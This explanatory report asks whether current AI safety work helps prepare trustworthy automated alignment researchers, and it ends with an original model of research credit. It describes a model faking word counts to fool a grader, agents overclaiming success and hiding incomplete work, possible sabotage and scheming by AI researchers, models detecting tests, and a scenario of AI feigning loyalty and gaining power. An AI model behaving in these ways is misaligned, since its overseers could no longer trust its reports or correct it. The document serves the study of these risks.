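# Present-day AI safety work as groundwork for automated alignment research, judged by people who expect alignment to be hard

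## What does it mean to value present safety work as groundwork?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find methods that will still work when the systems are far more capable than people. Most of them now study language models much like those already on the market, which they train, test, monitor and examine internally. Some people who expect alignment to be hard see little value in this work because they doubt its methods will hold for much more capable systems. But they could have another reason to value it. If AI systems end up doing much of the alignment research, work on present models may help make those AI researchers trustworthy, even if none of its methods work on systems more capable than them.

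OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) makes the disagreement concrete. It describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, to write a "confession" on request about the answer it had just given. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met them, and notes doubtful judgement calls. During training, a separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not lower the score for the main answer. When a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote false word counts after its sentences to trick the grader, then admitted in the confession that it had missed the target. Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. OpenAI calls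 the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data.

Suppose one of the researchers shows this result to a colleague who expects alignment to be hard, and the colleague asks how much it would help prevent a catastrophe. The colleague might add that a system far smarter than its graders could write whatever confession earned the most reward. The researcher can dispute that prediction, or she can accept it and answer that the method still helps with earlier AI systems, which people may ask to work on the problem of aligning the smarter ones.

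### Prosaic safety work and its origin

The confession experiment is an example of prosaic safety work, which is safety research on AI systems built with today's methods. Such work includes training, testing, oversight and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) of current language models. The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote about "prosaic" artificial general intelligence in November 2016. He meant a system that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one above 10%, and argued that alignment researchers should probably make it their largest focus. They could start at once because their proposals depended only weakly on the unknown technical details.

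"Prosaic" described the AI system, not the ambition of the research. Christiano wanted methods that would align superhuman systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns reward, and he saw no approach that anyone could yet implement. Some researchers thought the task infeasible, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that strong evidence against a solution here would be valuable, because people would then know to rely on coordination instead. His case therefore rested on finding methods that carry over to powerful systems, or on learning that such methods do not exist. The argument that present work prepares for automated alignment research adds a reason that he did not use.

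### What "alignment is hard" claims

People who expect alignment to be hard can still think that present models behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. One worry is that people will lose the ability to oversee them. People can correct a current model because they can read its work and establish what it did and whether it was wrong. They lose that check when a system is smarter than they are, and he thinks nobody has yet had to do without it. His other worry is that a model may behave well wherever people can inspect it, for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. Researchers have already seen this happen, but only in easy cases, where models that faked good behaviour wrote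 out their reasons in text that people could read.

Hubinger expects later models to hide such reasons better. He worries most about heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering money and influence helps a model succeed. In early 2024 he put a 20–25% chance on this route being catastrophic. In late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning route, and thought developers had done too little training of that kind to have really encountered the problem. He uses a scale of difficulty from interpretability researcher Chris Olah, which runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, up to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away easily detectable faults, alignment is closer in difficulty to building a steam engine. Hubinger thinks it remains very possible that alignment is as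 hard as the Apollo programme.

This view predicts that people will be able to correct present models, so the good behaviour of those models is only weak evidence against it. Later experiments may not settle the matter either, for a reason the pseudonymous writer plex (2026) gives in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*. Experimenters normally assume that their subject is not faking the data, but a superhuman system that understood the experiment could fake it.

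A claim about methods also differs from a forecast about outcomes. Someone who is pessimistic because they expect companies to neglect methods that would have worked has no reason to discount those methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

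There are roughly three positions on the methods themselves. The most hopeful is that present methods will probably suffice. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told Transformer that he had left his safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Garriga-Alonso's reasons are that models absorb an understanding of human values from the text they learn from, and that capabilities grow smoothly enough for developers to learn from many failures. The second reason matters more in this dispute because, if it is right, there is no point past which mistakes become irreversible.

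Others expect present methods to fail on superhuman systems but think they may work on systems about as capable as people. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reports large improvements in Anthropic's models between May and November 2025, as measured by an AI agent that tries to provoke misbehaviour and a second model that judges the result. But he calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He thinks researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than having to solve the superhuman case themselves now. He expects them to be able to check such a model because its work falls within their own expertise.

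The most pessimistic position is that present methods will fail on any AI able to help with alignment research, because an AI capable of solving the hard part of alignment would already have the abilities that make alignment hard. plex is less pessimistic and allows that well-behaved AI products might help. But plex argues that the research these products would have to do is more like technical philosophy than machine learning, and that they would have to avoid producing plausible nonsense as well as avoid plotting against their users.

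The bleakest position and Leike's differ on whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before or after the hard problems appear. Hubinger leaves this open. He supports using AI systems as alignment researchers, but warns that aligning them might itself require solving some of the hard problems if those problems appear first.

### The difficulty discount

The difficulty discount is the share by which someone lowers the value of work on present methods because they doubt those methods will carry over. Someone who expects the methods to fail later, and so values a year of work on current models a fifth as much as a year on the core problem, applies a discount of 80%.

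The discount matters most when people count how many researchers work on catastrophic risk from AI. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, estimated that 300 researchers worked full time on technical safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 in machine learning. He then reviewed the main research programmes and concluded that barely anyone was working on the core difficulty, which he took to be supervising systems too capable for people to supervise. He thought theoretical work was too detached from real models and doubted that interpretability would get far enough in time. He also expected training on human ratings, the standard way of making chatbots behave, to break down on superhuman systems.

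Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, so a steep discount does not require a belief that doom is likely. He said the closest thing the field had to a plausible plan was to use minimally aligned AI systems to help with alignment research, but he thought this was too much like improvisation to be the main plan.

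The nominal field has grown since then. A September 2025 tally of safety organisations found about 600 full-time technical posts, and probably missed many academics and others outside them. In March 2026 plex put the number of people worldwide who focus on what look like the main cruxes "somewhere in the mid tens". These figures imply that at most about one technical safety researcher in ten works on the core problem. Both are rough, and plex's is a personal estimate with no list of names behind it. Even so, the gap is large enough to affect funding decisions, because a funder who believes that fifty people work on a problem has far more reason to pay for one more than a funder who believes that six hundred do. If a pessimist has some other reason to credit work on current models, the right number for them lies between the two.

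### Direct value and groundwork value

Direct value is what a piece of work adds if its own methods carry over to much more capable systems. Pessimists usually apply the difficulty discount to this kind of value. Groundwork value is what a piece of work adds by making early AI researchers more trustworthy or their output easier to check. Early AI researchers are the first AI systems able to do alignment research about as well as top human experts. A single result can have both kinds of value, in very different amounts.

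For confessions, direct value depends on why the method works. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession's reward. Suppose that on a programming task, a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. The confession earns a separate reward. Even if a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, a true one earns more reward on average as long as the grader can verify it more than half the time, and a model that knows how it cheated can easily point to the evidence. An experiment with a grader that was bad at counting words fits this account. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, while its confessions grew more accurate over the same training.

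A pessimist could object that the argument holds only if the grader verifies true confessions more often than it accepts false ones, and that a system far more capable than its graders could reverse this. A grader that miscounts words is weak at one narrow skill, which is a smaller gap than being outclassed in general.

To be valuable as groundwork, a method has to work only up to the level of the early AI researchers. One of these might run several hundred experiments overnight. Its human colleagues could follow any one experiment but wouldn't have time to follow them all, so they would need an honest report of where it cut corners to know which to examine. Present systems often fail to give such a report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that when AI agents delegated a review and the result was incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83–100%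 of runs across six models. Fairly simple measures do seem to reduce the problem. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested what models report after a software tool fails. They falsely claimed success in 22.8% of cases by default, 9.3% after a plain instruction to be transparent, and 0.8% under stricter rules about evidence. These results don't show that a superhuman system would report honestly, but the measures can be valuable as groundwork without showing that.

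Honest reporting addresses only part of what can go wrong with an automated researcher. One danger is scheming, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A system that only games an occasional test does not qualify. Self-reporting may help somewhat to reveal scheming. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit simple errors also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. However, the experimenters put those objectives in the models' instructions, so the result might not extend to an objective that a model acquired in training.

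An automated researcher with no hidden objective can still make mistakes on hard-to-check tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. Experts can readily agree on whether the code for an experiment works, but they have much more trouble judging what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of such judgements. Confessions seem less useful for catching these mistakes. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer people's questions honestly without volunteering what they did not know to ask about.

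Both dangers grow as AI systems take over more of the work. Several researchers propose that this happen in stages, leading to a handoff, the point at which AI systems do nearly all the safety research and humans can no longer check or easily reverse it. People can still catch bad results before the handoff, but afterwards the quality of the research depends entirely on the AI systems doing it.

The colleague in the opening case can therefore put the direct value of confessions at zero and still consistently think they deserve credit as groundwork. Direct value depends on how methods perform on superhuman systems, while groundwork value depends on how they perform on systems near the human level. Someone who thinks present methods fail on any AI able to help with alignment research can consistently deny them that credit too. For someone who expects the methods to fail only later, the size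 of the credit depends on how much alignment research AI systems will do, how far distrust would limit its use, and whether someone would have done the same groundwork anyway.

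## Why hand a hard alignment problem to AI systems?

Expecting alignment to be hard can be a reason to want AI systems to work on it, if "hard" means that the problem needs a great deal of research. The more research it needs and the less time people have for it, the smaller the share they can do themselves. But if people don't know how to align a powerful AI, they also have little reason to trust one to help.

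### More research than people have time for

Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless rival whose AI systems are about to start improving themselves very quickly. The careful company can only protect against those systems by building extremely powerful AI of its own. To do that safely, it needs advances in machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy that would take human researchers 25 to 125 years at their usual pace. To make those advances in three months, it has to do research 100 to 500 times faster.

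Hiring cannot close a gap of that size, since doubling the number of researchers would at best halve the time, but AI researchers might. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny imagine a project that runs thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies for months, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, a team of AI researchers as large as the human field would do 12.5 years of work in three months. The company would still need to go two to ten times faster, and could try to do so by running more copies than there are human researchers. A hundred times as many copies would surely not do a hundred times as much work, but they would need to do at most ten times as much.

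The calculation changes if people insist on checking everything. If checking a result takes them a tenth of the time it would take to produce it, research could go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI systems were. Three months would then yield at most two and a half years of progress, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the company needs. On these assumptions, using AI systems as assistants is not enough, and at some point the company has to stop checking most of their work.

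All of these inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many years of research alignment needs, and AI systems that think quickly would still have to wait for experiments to run. The argument also depends on time being short. If governments could pause AI development for several decades, human researchers might do the work, so a pessimist who thinks such a pause is achievable has much less need for automated researchers. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith strongly favours slowing development but worries that long global pauses will be hard to achieve. He is most scared of scenarios in which AI systems do the work of making AI more capable while safety work still has to wait for slow and scarce humans.

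The need for more alignment research strengthens the case for using AI systems only if more research can overcome the difficulty. It won't persuade the most pessimistic critics, who expect present alignment methods to fail on any AI able to help.

### Aiming first for an expert-level researcher

The plan predates the systems that might carry it out. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He thought people might not be able to find a once-and-for-all solution. In *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he called his proposal a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

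Leike did not think this system had to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try more things in parallel. He found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and he wondered what the best of a million machine-generated ideas would look like. He thought the system could do without access to the open internet, and that it wouldn't have to tell people everything it knew as long as it sometimes told them something helpful. He admitted that such a system might be only a small step from one that speeds up AI development more than it speeds up alignment, but he answered that companies would probably automate machine-learning research anyway.

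He also answered people who doubt that humans can recognise good alignment research. If humans can't recognise it even with AI help, he argued, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either. Carlsmith shows why this answer is incomplete. When researchers read a colleague's paper, they usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good work, and they rely on that as well as on the text. They may lack such evidence about an AI, so they would have to judge its papers more strictly on their contents.

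OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast episode, describes a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Carlsmith gives the most careful argument for first building AI that can help align superintelligence. He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" and defines it as AI labour that safely performs all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He then compares two ways people could reach an aligned superintelligence, either by doing all the research themselves or by first building an alignment MVP and continuing with its help.

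Carlsmith claims that an alignment MVP is at least no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also do it by building the MVP first. They might also be able to build the MVP, an expert-level researcher, even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided. If both routes would work, he expects the one through the MVP to be faster, because building the MVP looks much easier to him and far more labour would then be available for aligning a superintelligence. He adds that people already think this way about making AI more capable, since nobody imagines human engineers building a superintelligence without help from increasingly capable AI systems.

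This argument compares the two paths without showing that either is feasible. It relies mostly on the claim that the first stage is much easier, which Carlsmith accepts is disputable. He used to ask how hard alignment would be for humans working alone, and now thinks that was the wrong question. This change matters for pessimists, who may well have been answering the old question when they estimated the difficulty.

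Carlsmith expects people to get a chance to use AI for alignment research. He thinks an AI capable of escaping human control could also do expert-level alignment research, so before any loss of control, somebody would probably have had a system that could do the research for some time. He worries more that people might fail to get good research out of it safely. The AI might deliberately sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Even without any hidden aim, it might flatter its users, cheat on their tests, or produce results they don't know how to judge. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on. Finally, a company might build an AI that can do the research and then give it too little time or computing power to finish.

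### How agent N would help align agent N+1

An expert-level researcher would not have to align a superintelligence in one step. Leike said in 2023 that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans and didn't think anyone else did, but he called aligning the next generation of models a substantially easier problem. People could work toward aligning a superintelligence by solving that easier problem repeatedly, each time with help from the latest system they trust.

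Researchers align one of these systems, agent N, check its work, and use it to train and test a somewhat more capable agent N+1, which then helps with agent N+2. In the early rounds, researchers might design the experiments, ask the agent to write the code and run them, and read all the results. A few rounds later, the agent might design the experiments, and researchers would read its summaries and look closely at a sample of the results. They hand over more each time because the work has become too fast or too difficult for them to follow, and because they have more evidence about how the agents behave. If they continue, they eventually reach the handoff.

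Carlsmith would also automate empirical alignment research first. This research can be tested by experiment, as when researchers try a new way of detecting deception on a model they have trained to deceive. He is fairly optimistic about automating it because humanity has a good record of judging ordinary science. That record is much weaker for conceptual alignment research, such as identifying new threats or deciding on an overall strategy, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He would therefore use the first AI researchers to run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate AI work and when to trust it, and then apply the results to conceptual research.

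He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level AI researcher without any major conceptual advance that they cannot test. He thinks it will mainly take a lot of empirical research of roughly the kind they already do. If he is right, most of the work that pessimists discount is work toward building that first AI researcher.

People can still supervise an AI researcher once it reaches expert level. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which fully automated research continues while people evaluate the output as it arrives, stepping in only when they find a problem. They might be able to do this even with systems somewhat better than they are.

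Each link needs its own evidence, though. Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese news summary of a post on how OpenAI measures alignment, reports the company's warning that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for a more capable one. One reason for concern, according to the summary, is that as models improve, they more often recognise that they are being tested. Small doubts also add up over a long chain. If every link had an independent 95% chance of holding, a chain of ten would hold about 60% of the time. The plan therefore looks much better if later links are more reliable than earlier ones, as Greenblatt and Stastny hope.

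### Deferring to the weakest AI that can do the work

Greenblatt and Stastny call a full handoff "deference". Besides research, it covers outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI, and strategic decisions.

Greenblatt and Stastny think that a company planning to defer to AI systems on safety research and strategy should choose systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate that work. They would prefer the first such systems to think no better than top human experts. More capable systems are more likely to be scheming, and people would find it harder to oversee their work or contain them before the handoff.

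Proponents of this handoff mostly reject the argument that a smarter AI would get the job done sooner, because expert-level AI systems might already run more than 30 times faster than humans. A much smarter system might do the work after the handoff 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times, but people would first need at least a few months to make the handoff safe, and a smarter AI would do little to shorten that time. The first AI systems could also decide whether to build a smarter one and defer to it, after much more analysis than people would have time for.

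Greenblatt and Stastny fear that companies will do the opposite and keep putting off the handoff while they train more powerful models, because handing over safety research sounds more frightening than further training. A company that did this would face the same decision later, with a more dangerous AI.

Greenblatt and Stastny hope to start with AI researchers inside what they call a "basin of good deference", though they do not expect these first systems to be perfectly aligned. An AI system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so without a catastrophe along the way. The image is of a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a small push. The idea extends an older one, that a sufficiently corrigible AI (one disposed to accept correction) would help people make it more corrigible still. Greenblatt and Stastny also ask for good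 judgement, because even an obedient AI could cause a disaster by building a more capable successor too soon.

It is uncertain whether such a basin exists. They are fairly confident that something like it does, but say nobody knows quite how it would work or how hard it would be to enter. They think a more likely problem is that it exists but is very hard to reach. It is hard to check whether an AI system is making the next handoff go well, so a system could seem to be doing this and still be outside the basin.

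Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for AI systems that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and that continue to do so through the equivalent of decades of work. People often object that the experts disagree about almost everything. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that the judgement of any of four well-known people in the field, including Rohin Shah and Nate Soares, would probably be good enough, even though the four disagree enormously. Poor priorities might make the work five times slower without greatly raising the risk, provided the AI systems had a moderate amount of time. They add that human researchers would have the same disagreements, so the objection is not a reason to leave the work to humans.

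Staying in the basin takes extra research, which they treat as a tax. The tax is the effort needed to keep a given level of capability safe, relative to the effort needed to reach that level. It could be close to zero if someone finds methods that keep working as systems improve, or safety could need ten times as much effort as capability. If the tax is 100% and a company can reach the next level in a month, it needs another month of safety work with the same resources. It can do that work without being overtaken only if it is at least a month ahead of anyone who would skip it.

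Greenblatt and Stastny suggest adding up this tax over a whole period of rapid self-improvement and expressing it as lead time, for instance three months. The AI systems could gain some of that time by negotiating with rivals or spreading good safety methods. Greenblatt and Stastny also think safety work gains more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capability work does, so the tax might fall during the period.

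Given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month, they put the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at "pretty high" (">90%?"). This figure covers only what happens after a good start. If the chance of a good start were 50%, a 90% chance of success from there would add 45 percentage points to the overall chance. Most of their discussion also assumes that people have dealt separately with scheming and anything else that could make tests of the AI's behaviour badly misleading.

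They are much less comfortable about getting to that start in a hurry. They write that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks", and they would far rather have more time for safety work. People would need to test whether an AI does good work on tasks where nobody can check the answer, and designing such tests takes a lot of human labour and taste. They expect this to be a huge mess if people have only a few months, and much easier with a few years. Even so, they think a rushed handoff is probably the best option for a company that cannot gain any time. They leave the argument for another occasion, but mention that the next company in line might be even less likely to succeed.

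### What present methods now have to achieve

The whole case for groundwork depends on changing the target for present methods. Under the plan, they have to work on an AI about as capable as a top human researcher rather than on a superintelligence, because that AI will have the job of finding methods for smarter systems.

Greenblatt is the clearest example of someone who expects alignment to be hard and thinks AI systems will have to do the research. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he says he thinks aligning wildly superhuman AI with any degree of safety (something like a less than 30% chance of takeover) would need large advances beyond "very prosaic approaches", although massive progress in an ambitious direction such as interpretability might be enough. He also expects that people won't be able to judge much of the AI systems' research effectively.

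This is one reason he worries about faults in current models that others might see as a nuisance. He finds that on difficult tasks the models oversell their work, play down problems, and sometimes cheat without making that clear. He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, because the AI tries to make its work look good instead of making it good. If an AI researcher with this fault were asked to align its successor, it might hand in a persuasive report on a method that does not work, and people who could not check the method would have only the report to go on. They would then use the faulty method to build the successor and ask it to align the next one.

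Greenblatt thinks this kind of misalignment would eventually cause an existential catastrophe if nobody fixed it. He also sees more direct routes to disaster, in which stronger versions of it lead an AI to seize power. But even without those routes, the misalignment would be worth fixing because of the danger it poses to a handoff.

The new target helps only if AI systems spend some time good enough to take over the research but not yet far beyond human level. Greenblatt and Stastny give a reason to doubt this. Some of the work involves subjects with very little data, so an AI might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as a top expert does. Such an AI could also train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and might soon become vastly superhuman. Methods that work only near human level would then be useful only briefly. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AIs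 can do the research without learning this efficiently, by using more data and other advantages. But they are not confident, and they say the possibility that AIs will need this ability makes deference substantially less attractive.

Companies could make the period longer by waiting to train more capable systems. They could also put extra effort into the skills that safety research needs, so that AI systems become useful for it at a lower level of general capability. Either choice would make methods that work near the human level more valuable.

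### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People can make a handoff without deciding to. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for comment. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. In a decision handoff, the AI systems make the decisions, either formally or because the people in charge approve whatever the systems recommend.

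People already hand over trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets a model write most of her code may be unable to spot a security hole that it inserted on purpose, so she has handed over trust. If she also stops choosing how to organise the code and accepts every suggestion, she has handed over decisions. The scenario describes both on a large scale. In September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 have helped to build their own network security and are now designing and aligning Agent-5. If Agent-4 is only pretending to be loyal, its descendants may end up controlling the world, even though humans still give all the orders. By July 2028, in the branch of the story where things go better, an AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The human committee above it doesn't object, because each time it objected before, the AI patiently persuaded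 its members that they were wrong. Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone trying to predict the kingdom's policy would study the vizier.

Trust is usually handed over before decisions, because it is hard to picture AI systems making all the important decisions while other safeguards still reliably prevent them from taking over. Kokotajlo's group expects most powerful actors to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits. The group also expects these actors to hand over decisions too late, keeping people involved long after their involvement mostly slows things down. That could leave the world with AI systems that are able to seize power but not allowed to work on problems they could solve.

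Before handing over trust, people need good reason to think that the AI is not scheming and will accept correction. To hand over decisions, they also need to know that it has good judgement and shares their aims. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity board choosing a chief executive. A candidate might be completely honest and willing to follow orders, but still run the charity in a way the board never wanted.

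Greenblatt replied to Kokotajlo's draft that by deference he means something close to a complete handover of decisions, at least on safety within an AI company. For that, he wants AI systems that are wise and competent on tasks nobody can check, that really try to do those tasks well, and that do not seek power for themselves. He suspects that the first two will be harder to get in practice. He also disagrees with Kokotajlo's rule of thumb that people should hand over trust only to trustworthy systems. He thinks giving up control could well be right despite a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo's draft also makes some allowance for that case.

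Another reader of the draft found the idea of a trust handoff unclear. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but nobody would say that the shareholders handed over trust on a particular day. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight remains, how good the checks are, and how far power is concentrated in a single AI. Kokotajlo agrees that both handovers are matters of degree. The objection makes it harder to say when they happen, but his warning about trust mostly still holds. If companies are likely to let AI systems gain dangerous power without much evidence that they deserve it, then work on making those systems trustworthy is useful even to someone who thinks nobody should ever plan a handoff.

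### What OpenAI and Anthropic say now

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are working towards automated alignment research, though neither describes a full handoff. In September 2026, OpenAI said it aims to build an automated AI researcher to work "under human supervision" on both deep learning and alignment, so that each round of improvement can support the next. By its own measurements, it had already built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the full researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

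Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people at OpenAI still set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. In Kokotajlo's terms, they have kept the decisions. How much trust they have handed over depends on whether they would notice if the agents did the work badly on purpose.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sounds less comfortable with where this leads. Writing for OpenAI, he says he strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He calls for "extreme caution" and is concerned that nobody is prepared for the consequences. He says OpenAI will keep looking for technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, and will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to.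 Fortune reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear it. OpenAI is building the AI researcher that the plan requires, and Pachocki expects that systems like it may soon speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

At Anthropic, Leike still wants a model that researchers can trust to do alignment research as well as they do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make a more limited claim in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and appeared on its Alignment Science blog. They conclude that automating research on well-understood failures, such as deception and flattery, "may be practical in the near term". They chose these failures because public benchmarks can measure whether a fix works, so the result does not depend on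 fallible human judgement. They distinguish such failures from tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. Greenblatt and Stastny's plan would eventually give AI systems tasks of this harder kind, and nobody would be able to check the answers.

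## How much does a handoff plan reduce the difficulty discount?

Pessimists who expect AI systems to take over alignment research have a reason to discount present safety work less. For most pessimists, the discount shrinks only modestly. It shrinks a lot only for those confident in nearly every step of the handoff plan, and hardly at all for those who expect AI systems to fail at the hard problems just as people would.

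### A small model of the credit

The model below is original to this report, and its inputs are illustrative, not published estimates. It measures work in units of one researcher working full time on the core problem. If a pessimist gives work on present systems a credit of 0.24, she thinks about four people doing it contribute as much as one person on the core problem, and her difficulty discount is 76%.

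Without a handoff plan, only direct value counts:

q0 = (1 − h) × e + h × r

Here h is the probability that alignment is hard, meaning that present methods will fail on much more capable systems. The work's relevance is e if alignment is easy and r if it is hard. In all the cases below, e is 1 and r is 0.05. A pessimist who puts h at 0.8 gets an expected relevance of 0.24, with 0.2 from the chance that alignment is easy and 0.04 from the little that carries over if it is hard.

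A handoff plan adds groundwork value:

q1 = q0 + h × p × k × a × s − x

- p is the chance that, if alignment is hard, people hand the decisive research to early AI researchers.
- k is how far the work makes those AI researchers trustworthy, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (all the difference).
- a is additionality, the share of the work that nobody would otherwise have done in time.
- s is the chance that trustworthy AI researchers then solve the problem in time.
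- x is any harm the work does, in the same unit.

The groundwork term includes h because the first formula already gives the work full credit if alignment is easy.

The value of p is a forecast, so a pessimist can set it high while thinking that a handoff is a terrible idea. "Bumpers", a proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, gives her some reason to set it high. It warns that a definitive solution could easily take many years, and argues that developers can't count on being able to wait that long before using early AGI (artificial general intelligence) for safety research, because the industry is competitive and governments barely regulate it. Someone who expects a long international pause would set p much lower.

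### Three pessimists

The table applies the formulas to three people who differ in how hard they think alignment is and how much they trust the plan. Each headcount is that person's credit multiplied by 600, roughly the number of technical safety posts in the September 2025 tally. Harm is zero in all three cases.

| | Moderate pessimist | Pessimist who trusts the plan | Strong pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
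| h (alignment is hard) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| p (handoff happens) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| k (work makes AI researchers trustworthy) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| a (additionality) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| s (AI researchers succeed) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Credit without the plan | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.098 |
| Credit with the plan | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.100 |
| People out of 600, without the plan | 144 | 144 | 59 |
| People out of 600, with the plan | 184 | 393 | 60 |

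The moderate pessimist used to think that the 600 researchers were worth 144 people on the core problem. The handoff plan raises her estimate by 40, to 184, which lowers her discount from 76% to 69%. That is a worthwhile gain, but she would still rather fund one person on the core problem than three on present systems.

The pessimist who trusts the plan has the same view of alignment, including the same doubt that present methods will work on a superintelligence, but her discount is 35%. Her extra 249 people come entirely from her confidence in the handoff and in what present work contributes to it. The strong pessimist gains about one person, a gain far smaller than the uncertainty in any of his inputs.

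### One low number removes most of the credit

None of the moderate pessimist's views about the plan is extreme. She thinks that a handoff is more likely than not, that the work supplies more than half of what would make AI researchers trustworthy, and that those researchers would have a 40% chance of succeeding. The groundwork credit is still only 0.067 because the terms are multiplied together. If p, k, a and s were all 0.5, their product would be about 0.06. All four would have to be about 0.84 for the product to reach 0.5.

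One low number can also cancel most of the effect of several high ones. If the pessimist who trusts the plan cut s from 0.8 to 0.02 and changed nothing else, her total would fall from 393 people to 150, only six more than she would have counted without any plan.

This affects which arguments are worth having. Suppose some researchers persuade the strong pessimist that a handoff is certain, that their work makes all the difference to whether the AI researchers are trustworthy, and that nobody else would have done it. His total rises from 60 people to 70. He still thinks trustworthy AI researchers would have a 2% chance of success, and none of their arguments gave him a reason to change that estimate.

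Changing his mind about s alone would help more, but it would only double his total. If he came to think that trustworthy AI researchers were almost certain to succeed, the total would rise to about 117 people. He would still doubt that present work does much to make them trustworthy, and that doubt depends on evidence about particular kinds of work.

### How difficulty returns

Under a handoff plan, automated researchers have to find the methods that work on a superintelligence, and whatever makes that hard for people may also make it hard for AIs. A pessimist who removes some difficulty from the first formula may therefore have to add it back through s.

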